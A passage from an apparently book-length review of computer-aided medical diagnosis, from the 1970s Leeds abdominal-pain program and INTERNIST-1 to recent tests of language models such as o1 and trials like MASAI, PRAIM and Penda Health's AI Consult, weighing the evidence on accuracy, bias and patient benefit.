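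This result depends heavily on the assumption that the symptoms are unrelated. If every patient with the first symptom also had the second, the second would add no information and the right answer would still be 73%. A program that multiplied anyway would count the same evidence twice, much as MYCIN could with its weak rules.

The Leeds team tested the program in 1971 on 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit with sudden abdominal pain. Unlike the MYCIN cases, these were current patients, but their doctors did not see the computer's answers during the study. The program's first-choice diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, registrars (doctors in specialist training) in 77.0%, and the more junior house surgeons in 72.2% of the cases they saw.

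This is much stronger evidence than the MYCIN study. The team tried to include every eligible patient instead of picking interesting ones, and an operation usually revealed the true diagnosis. The program made 25 errors and the senior doctors made 62, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The program also used only what the registrar had recorded at the first examination, while the senior doctors sometimes saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer.

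Most of the program's advantage came from telling appendicitis apart from pain with no apparent cause. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have non-specific pain, and the program did so in only six. Some of the doctors' errors may have been deliberate caution, since missing appendicitis is dangerous. But the doctors also identified only 75 of the 85 patients who did have appendicitis, while the program identified 84. Surgeons performed over twenty operations that found nothing to treat, and they kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for more than eight hours before deciding to operate.

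The program had an easier task in one respect, because it chose from only seven diagnoses. Eight patients had other conditions, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and the team fairly counted all eight cases as errors. The program would have made more of these errors at a hospital with a wider mix of diseases. The team also counted as errors two cases in which the doctors couldn't agree on the findings.

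The program relied on the registrar's judgements, such as whether the patient's abdomen felt rigid when pressed. As in Dawes's Hodgkin's example, people gathered the facts and the formula was better at combining them. The system later spread beyond Leeds, and Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied its use in eight centres.

### Attempts to cover all of internal medicine

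MYCIN and the Leeds program each covered a small area of medicine. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. It took 15 person-years to build and held profiles of more than 500 diseases, based on the medical literature and advice from clinicians.

The program gave each disease a score. It added points for findings the disease would explain, and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease left unexplained. It then compared the leading disease with its rivals. Two diseases counted as rivals if together they explained no more findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. When a disease led its nearest rival by at least 90 points, the program accepted it, set aside the findings it explained, and repeated the process on the remaining findings.

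In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on 19 published teaching cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital, which together contained 43 major diagnoses. In these exercises, an invited expert discusses a difficult case before the pathologist reveals the diagnosis.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Expert discussants |
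|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Right, as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases diagnosed that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), compared with 28 (65%) for the hospital's doctors and 35 (81%) for the expert discussants. It named slightly fewer wrong diseases than either group. However, the selection of cases favoured the program. The researchers looked through 42 cases and excluded 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge. They did not exclude cases for being unfamiliar to the doctors or discussants.

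The program's most common error was attributing a symptom to the wrong disease. In one case, it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure, although low potassium can itself trigger that disorder. The disease profiles listed causes and effects together, so the program could not distinguish them. It also did not account for the order in which symptoms appeared, and it counted related findings, such as the same pigment in blood and urine, as separate evidence. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use with patients.

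By the early 1990s, several broad diagnostic programs were on sale. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases, which ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. The experts and the programs each produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for every case. No program scored best on all the measures.

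A program's ranked list of diagnoses can still help a doctor who has overlooked something. Friedman (1999) reports a test in which 216 faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students each diagnosed nine cases, first alone and then with Iliad or QMR. They listed the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using the program and 45.4% afterwards. Part of this improvement, about one case in 17, may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

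### Why MYCIN never went into routine use

Yu and colleagues thought that MYCIN could help doctors with little experience of these infections, and they called for further study in a clinical setting. But hospitals never adopted it for routine care. *The Problem of Evaluation* divides the development of an expert system into nine steps, from design to general release. Testing the quality of the advice is only the fourth. The fifth is finding out whether doctors will accept the program, and the chapter notes that almost no expert system had been formally tested for this.

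Doctors had several reasons to hesitate. They had to sit at a terminal and answer dozens of questions, copying in laboratory results that were already in the patient's record, and the program gave advice on only a few kinds of infection. Someone also had to update the rules as new drugs and studies appeared. One member of the team worried that specialists elsewhere would reject the certainty factors chosen at Stanford, and the low agreement among the evaluators suggests her worry was justified. Yu and colleagues left open what the program would cost, what its legal implications were, and whether it would improve patients' care.

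The Leeds program was much easier to use. Doctors filled in a form in ordinary English and read a printout, and they needed no knowledge of computers. The program also dealt with a problem that the surgical unit saw almost every day, whereas an ordinary doctor might go a long time without seeing a case of meningitis that called for MYCIN.

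## Image readers and language models tested on past cases

Programs that read X-rays, scans and photographs work directly from the image, so they do some of the fact-finding that people had to do for the early diagnostic programs.

### How a network learns to read a scan

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers for the brightness of each point. Networks for images usually begin with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture. Suppose each of a filter's three rows has the weights −1, 0 and 1. The network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the point beneath it and adds up the nine results, and it repeats this at every position. The sum is 0 over an even patch of tissue. It is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570 over a vertical edge with a brightness of 10 on the left and 200 on the right, so a high sum marks an edge. Later layers apply more filters to these sums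 and respond to curves, textures and eventually whole structures. The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1 for a given disease.

The filters' weights are set by training, as in any neural network, using thousands of scans whose diagnoses the researchers already know. If the network gives a scan with cancer a score of 0.3, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A network can memorise its training scans, so researchers use a second set to choose the best version and keep a third for the final test.

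A network trained on doctors' readings of scans will copy many of the doctors' mistakes, so biopsies or years of follow-up are a better source for the diagnoses it learns from.

### Reader studies

In a reader study, researchers give the same past images to a program and a group of doctors and check both against the true diagnosis. In 2016, Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported that a network could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as eye specialists. In 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues, also at Google, reported that a network had outperformed radiologists on mammograms. Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019 and found that programs and professionals performed roughly equally, but that few studies had tested both on the same patients or tested the program on patients from a new location.

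*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), or PANORAMA, did both. The researchers trained a program on CT scans of 2,224 patients from the Netherlands and the United States, tuned it on another 86, and tested it on 1,130 patients from hospitals in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. On 391 of the test patients, they compared the program with 68 radiologists from 12 countries, who had a median of nine years' experience. Tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up showed that 144 of the 391 had pancreatic cancer and 247 did not.

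Suppose a program flags 120 of the 144 patients with cancer and clears 210 of the 247 without it. (These counts are invented, but a program with PANORAMA's overall score could produce them.) Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags:

120 ÷ 144 = 83%.

Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears:

210 ÷ 247 = 85%.

The program raises an alarm when a patient's score is above a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. PANORAMA therefore used a measure that covers all possible cutoffs, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random patient with cancer gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program's area was 0.92 and the radiologists' average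 was 0.88. The 144 patients with cancer and 247 without it form 35,568 pairs, so the program put about 32,700 pairs in the right order, and the radiologists' average corresponds to about 31,300.

The researchers had fixed their analysis in advance, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). The hospitals in Sweden and Norway were also new to the program, which gives some protection against shortcuts, patterns in the data that predict the answer but have nothing to do with the disease. But 0.88 is an average over 68 people, and the best of them may have matched or beaten the program.

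The patients were also unusual, since 37% of them had cancer. With the invented counts above, 120 of the program's 157 alarms are correct. If a hospital ran the program with the same sensitivity and specificity on 10,000 routine scans, 60 of which showed cancer, it would find 50 of the 60 but also raise about 1,490 false alarms. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

### From narrow systems to general-purpose models

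PANORAMA's program is a narrow system, trained to look for one kind of cancer in one kind of scan. Most recent comparisons of diagnostic reasoning test large language models instead. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a preview of one such model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December. OpenAI built o1 for general use rather than for medicine, and it also writes computer code and answers questions about history.

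This makes the new results a poor guide to what narrow systems can do. If o1, a general-purpose model, diagnoses better than a doctor, that suggests a program can reach expert level without specialising, but it doesn't strengthen the case for narrow programs like MYCIN or PANORAMA's.

Unlike the Leeds program, a general-purpose language model reads ordinary notes and can name any disease. Tests of these models also have to guard against the possibility that the training data included the published test cases.

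### o1 on written cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports five experiments on written cases and a sixth on real emergency patients. An earlier version, from 2024, was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the final title omits "superhuman".

The first experiment used 143 teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the kind of case on which INTERNIST-1 had found 58% of the diagnoses. The preview version of o1 listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. It did slightly better on cases published before its training data ended (79.8%) than on later ones (73.5%). That difference could easily be chance, but the percentages imply that only 34 cases were later, which is too few to rule out that memorized cases raised its score.

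Three of the other experiments reused cases that doctors had answered in earlier studies.

| Cases and measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 (an older OpenAI model) | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 virtual patients, perfect scores for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | not tested | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| 5 cases on what to do next, median share of points | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
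| 6 diagnostic cases, median share of points | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The six diagnostic cases come from the 1994 study in which Berner and colleagues tested four commercial programs. The cases remain unpublished, so o1 is unlikely to have seen them. The evidence for o1's lead over doctors is weakest on these cases, because there are so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 points behind to 40.9 points ahead. On the virtual patients, o1's written reasoning scored far higher than the doctors', but o1 was not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss.

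In the remaining experiment, o1 and GPT-4 estimated the probability of disease before and after a test result, in five cases that 553 practitioners had already answered. o1 was modestly better than GPT-4 overall. The practitioners' estimates varied much more than either model's.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the sixth experiment, the team randomly selected patients who had been admitted from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to a medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covers 76 of them. o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each read the record as it stood at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses. At the first stage, triage, the record held little more than a nurse's note, the patient's main complaint and vital signs such as blood pressure. The second stage added the emergency doctor's notes,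 laboratory results and imaging reports, and the third added the notes from admission.

The table shows the number of patients whose list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Brodeur and colleagues report.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
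| After the emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

o1's lead over the first physician was nine patients at triage, eight at the second stage and two at admission. Over the second physician it was 13, then 15, then nine. The team found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. One reason may be that the later notes included the treating doctors' own reasoning and plans, so by then everyone was partly reading somebody else's diagnosis.

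Two other attending physicians judged the lists. According to the earlier version of the paper, they were Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, both co-authors of the study, who had also read each patient's full record and decided what the final diagnosis was. They were not told which lists came from a machine, and a separate program had rewritten all the lists in a uniform style, for example by spelling out abbreviations. One judge said he could not tell the source of 84% of the lists, and the other said the same of 94%. The first judge correctly identified the source of about 15% of all lists, which suggests that he was usually right when he guessed, so the blinding was good but imperfect. The judges gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their disagreements.

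This is the strongest of the six experiments because the patients were real and randomly chosen, and the doctors worked from the same records as o1. But two doctors are a small sample. At the second stage, their scores differed by seven patients, almost as much as the better doctor's score differed from o1's.

### Objections to the Science study

The task was narrower than the headlines suggested, since o1 wrote a second opinion and no patient's treatment depended on it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to a press release that said o1 had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Emergency doctors also examine patients, and often the most urgent thing they must decide is whether someone can safely go home, which may not require an exact diagnosis. Brodeur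 and colleagues concede this and call the experiment a proof of concept.

The two physicians were also internal medicine specialists, and diagnosing a patient from a triage note is closer to an emergency doctor's daily work than to theirs. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* compared language models with expert physicians on emergency cases. The physicians were right in 92% of cases and three versions of ChatGPT in 97–99%, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the models were better. The cases were probably too easy to reveal a difference, because all the scores were close to 100%.

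The critic allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, also complains that the scoring in the cases about what to do next could reward long answers. One question, on a patient who was losing weight, offered 19 points across 22 items and took nothing off for unnecessary tests. Asking whether the patient had enough to eat earned one point, the same as a scan of the abdomen. In one of the journal cases, o1 proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The judges still rated the plan "helpful". Peter Brodeur himself told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might get the diagnosis right but also suggest tests that expose the patient to harm.

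This objection seriously weakens the comparison of 89% with 34%, but it does not explain everything. Length costs GPT-4 nothing either, and it scored only 42% on the same cases. In the journal cases, o1's first choice alone was right 52% of the time. By comparison, the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cites a study of 302 such cases in which doctors had the right answer anywhere in their top ten only 44.4% of the time. And no list in the emergency experiment could have more than five entries. (allenlimd describes the 67.1% at triage as cases in which o1 ranked the right diagnosis first, but it counts a correct or very close diagnosis anywhere among the five.)

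Except in the emergency experiment, the doctors' scores came from earlier studies. Between November 2023 and April 2024, for example, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* collected the doctors' answers to the cases about what to do next. The cases were the same, but allenlimd points out that different graders may have been stricter or more lenient.

The study also did not examine which patients o1 misdiagnosed. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that o1 might make more mistakes with elderly people or those who don't speak English. The study's 76 patients, all from one Boston hospital, are too few to test this.

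Xing also points out that doctors who had GPT-4's help scored 41% on what to do next, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored alone, and he suspects that they deferred to it. On the diagnostic cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which looks more like doctors ignoring good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the diagnostic trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared when doctors used it.

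### Does uncertainty favour the model or the doctor?

Another study from April 2026 seems to contradict the triage result. Rao, Esmail and Lee, with colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, tested 21 language models on 29 published cases, revealing each case in stages. According to the group's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the facts. But every model failed more than 80% of the time when it had to list possible diagnoses early on.

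The two studies defined failure very differently. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* explains that in Rao and colleagues' study, an answer failed unless it was fully correct. If the reference answer had five diagnoses and a model named four of them, including the one the patient had, Rao and colleagues would count a failure, while Brodeur and colleagues would count a success. Rao's standard makes sense if the main worry is overlooking a dangerous possibility, but an 80% failure rate does not mean that the models' answers were usually far from correct.

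The comparator also differs. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that medical students scored the models against the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. Such a score doesn't show whether a doctor would have done better. o1 also did worse when it had less information, diagnosing 51 patients correctly at triage and 62 at admission, but the two physicians did worse still. It can therefore be true that language models are weak at the uncertain start of a case and that at least some doctors are weaker when they have only the same written notes.

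### Choosing the questions as well as the answer

In most of these evaluations, someone else had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run, but Microsoft's MAI-DxO had to decide for itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 New England Journal of Medicine cases into step-by-step exercises. The program or doctor starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests that each have a price, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for.

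MAI-DxO is a set of procedures for running ordinary language models, which its developers designed with physicians. It raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. The developers say that with the best models it was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, and cheaper. The test cases came from a journal that prints them because they are unusual, and few doctors will have seen many of the diseases, so the same ratio should not be expected in patients with chest pain or a cough.

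Ferber and colleagues ran a similar test on more ordinary hospital cases, which the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises. Their system worked inside a copy of an electronic record system and had to recognise eight diagnoses. On 311 cases, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. This gap of about ten points is much smaller than Microsoft's. The system also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. The researchers generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which were written after doctors had made the diagnosis.

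### When the doctor can see the patient

In a 2025 study, Google's research system AMIE and 20 primary care doctors used text chat to diagnose actors playing patients. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the doctors. But doctors rarely diagnose people this way, and they couldn't observe the patients' breathing, colour or movements.

Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, announced in April 2026, can see and hear the patient over video. In *AI co-clinician*, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) report that the system answered 97 of 98 realistic written questions from primary care without a critical error. In simulated video visits, however, primary care doctors beat it in all seven areas assessed, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. Their lead was largest in physical examinations and in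 noticing warning signs of serious illness.

This fits the older pattern in which people are better at finding the facts and programs are better at combining them, but the pattern may not last. In *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, Palepu (2026) announced in August that AMIE had shown "expert-level" ability in video visits with actors, and that evaluators had rated its history-taking, diagnoses and communication favourably. The announcement includes no scores for AMIE or for the doctors in the study, so readers can't tell from it whether programs now find the facts as well as people do.

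## Diagnostic systems in trials and routine care

Testing a program on past cases measures how often it is right, but not whether doctors will act on its answers or whether patients will be better off if they do. Suppose doctors would miss 50 diagnoses among 1,000 patients, and a program would catch 30 of them. If the doctors act on half of those 30 warnings, 15 more patients get the right diagnosis. If the diagnosis improves the outcome for a third of those 15, five patients benefit, but false alarms may harm some of the other 950.

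In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign the program to patients or doctors, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the program. Because doctors can ignore the program, most such trials compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, and do not test whether the program alone would beat either group.

### Two older cases

In their 1986 study of the Leeds program for abdominal pain, Adams and colleagues reported that doctors at eight centres diagnosed more accurately once they had the system. The system included a structured form, which reminded doctors to ask every question, and feedback on how their diagnoses had turned out. Both could make a doctor better without the computer, and prompt feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for real expertise. Much of the gain may have come from the form and the feedback rather than from the computer's use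 of Bayes' rule.

American clinics began buying software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms in the late 1990s, after encouraging early tests on past images. The software was already in wide use when *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared clinics that adopted it with clinics that didn't. Radiologists who had the software called more women back and ordered more biopsies without clearly finding more cancers, and their overall accuracy fell. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined newer digital images and also found no improvement.

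Neither study was a randomised trial. A likely reason for the disappointing results is that cancers are rare in screening. If software puts two false marks on each of 1,000 mammograms, radiologists have to dismiss 2,000 marks to find the five or six real cancers. They may start ignoring the marks, or call back women who don't have cancer.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a newer program inside Sweden's national screening service. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 105,934 women at four sites entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's X-rays, the image archive randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard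 in Europe.

In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before switching on the program's marks. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the program was obviously wrong. Before each session, the radiologists threw a die to decide which group's scans they would read.

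At least one radiologist read every scan, so MASAI compared one or two radiologists who had the program with two who did not.

| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

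Screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the program's group, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). False alarms were almost equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the program.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. A woman treated for one of these is harmed by surgery she did not need. The breakdown of the 76 extra cancers is fairly reassuring. Of these, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and none of that increase was in the lowest grade.

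A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. They include cancers that radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly. The trial mainly tested whether halving the number of readings for most scans would increase the number of interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept the program if it raised the rate by less than 20%.

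Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI program (95% confidence interval 35% lower to 18% higher). The program narrowly passed the test of non-inferiority, but the 12% drop could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity, with interval cancers counted as misses, was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it.

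The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the program's group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, yet screening found 76 more cancers in the program's group. If those extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some perhaps never. Every cancer found raises the measured sensitivity, even a harmless one, so sensitivity can't distinguish between these possibilities.

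Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the trial covered one country, one AI program and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. Beginners might benefit more from the program than the experienced radiologists in Malmö did, or be misled by it more.

### When radiologists choose which scans to read with the program

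A German study, PRAIM, was over four times as large and much closer to ordinary practice, but it had no random assignment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use a program from the company Vara. (Several of the study's authors work for Vara.)

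The program tagged 57% of the scans as normal because they looked clearly harmless. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which alerted a radiologist only after they had read the scan without help and judged it harmless. The radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but two radiologists read each scan, and the other one might have caught some of them. Radiologists using the program also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans it had tagged as normal.

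Letting radiologists choose which software to use seriously biased the comparison. They could see the "normal" tags in the list of scans waiting to be read. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it let them enlarge all four views of the breasts at once. Scans with cancer therefore tended to end up in the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

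They gave each scan a weight based on which radiologists had read it and whether the program had tagged it as normal. A scan counted most if it could about as easily have landed in either group, and very little if those radiologists nearly always, or almost never, used the program for scans of that kind. The weighting changed the results a good deal:

| Per 1,000 women | With the program | Without it |
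|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the program and called back about the same number of women. In the raw figures they called back many more, so the claim that the program caused no extra alarms rests entirely on the weighting. The researchers repeated the analysis in several other ways and got similar answers, and a placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, found almost none. This is good evidence that the weighting worked, but it can correct only for the reasons that someone recorded. If radiologists also moved scans between the two kinds of software because of something they noticed in the picture, the bias would remain. (It might well make the program look worse than it is.)

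MASAI found a similar gain without needing these corrections, which makes PRAIM more believable. PRAIM is less reassuring about overdiagnosis. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but about 0.6 per 1,000 were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The study also ended too early to count interval cancers.

### Doctors with a language model

Diagnosing a patient from written notes is a more open task than reading a scan, and the first trial found almost no benefit from AI help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 25 of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4, while the other 25 used their usual resources, such as Google or medical reference sites. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases and earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against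 each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians' median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated benefit to the physicians was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. It is unclear why access to GPT-4 helped so little. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts mattered, because the researchers had refined theirs in advance and the physicians had to improvise. Eight of the 50 physicians had never used a language model before. The score for GPT-4 alone is also uncertain, since it comes from only three attempts at the same six cases.

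A related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, randomised 92 physicians to work through five cases about what to do next, with or without GPT-4. Here access to GPT-4 did seem to help. The median score was 41% with it and 34% without it, though both groups missed most of the points.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused Goh's six cases but changed how the physicians worked with the model. They set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its own assessment with the physician's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise both. Of the 70 physicians, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered on their own first, and could revise after seeing the model's opinion, scored 82%. The physicians' unaided score was 75%.

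This suggests that the way Goh's physicians used GPT-4 held them back more than stubbornness did, but the trial doesn't prove it. The trial had no separate group without the model. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the model's opinion, and some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again, as in the earlier test of Iliad and QMR. The designers also wanted the model's opinion to be independent, and instructed it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway, which would make it less valuable as a second opinion.

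Even with the better method, the physicians did not beat the model. The model alone scored 87% according to the results section, or 90% according to the abstract, and neither way of working with it produced a significantly different score.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

All of these physicians worked from written cases. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a language model in the care of real patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship, provide most of the care there.

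Penda's first version of the tool, AI Consult, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the notes or the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow means advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red means a warning they must acknowledge before continuing. Getting the colours right took a lot of work. At first, the tool gave red warnings for so many missing details in patients' histories that Penda had to relax the threshold.

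*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The diagnostic figure corresponds to errors in roughly 29 visits per 100 with the tool, compared with 35 without it.

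The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result. A more basic problem is that the reviewers judged the care from the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will make their care look better even if they treat patients as before. When Penda phoned the patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the tool's group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

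*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

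The adjusted result is in the opposite direction, with the odds of treatment failure 23% lower when clinicians had the tool. The trial assigned clinicians rather than patients, so the share of patients whose clinician had the tool varied widely between clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics, so the adjusted figure is probably the better one. But its confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool prevented treatment failures.

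The tool did improve the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. However, it did not clearly improve the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or the detection of high blood pressure.

The trial also measured how often clinicians turned down good advice, which Goh's trial could not. Experts judged 918 of 1,000 red-alert responses to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

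Some patients may still have benefited a great deal. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to a likely heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed it. Such cases are too rare to change an average over thousands of patients, most of whom recover within two weeks anyway. Failures occurred in about 2% of patients, so even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the findings may not apply to richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

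### Loss of skill

A doctor who gets used to help from a program may become worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Programs can mark suspected growths on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which such programs raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

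In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had begun using such a program performed without it. According to the same review, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they began using the program and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000, which is worrying if the program breaks down or a doctor moves to a hospital without one.

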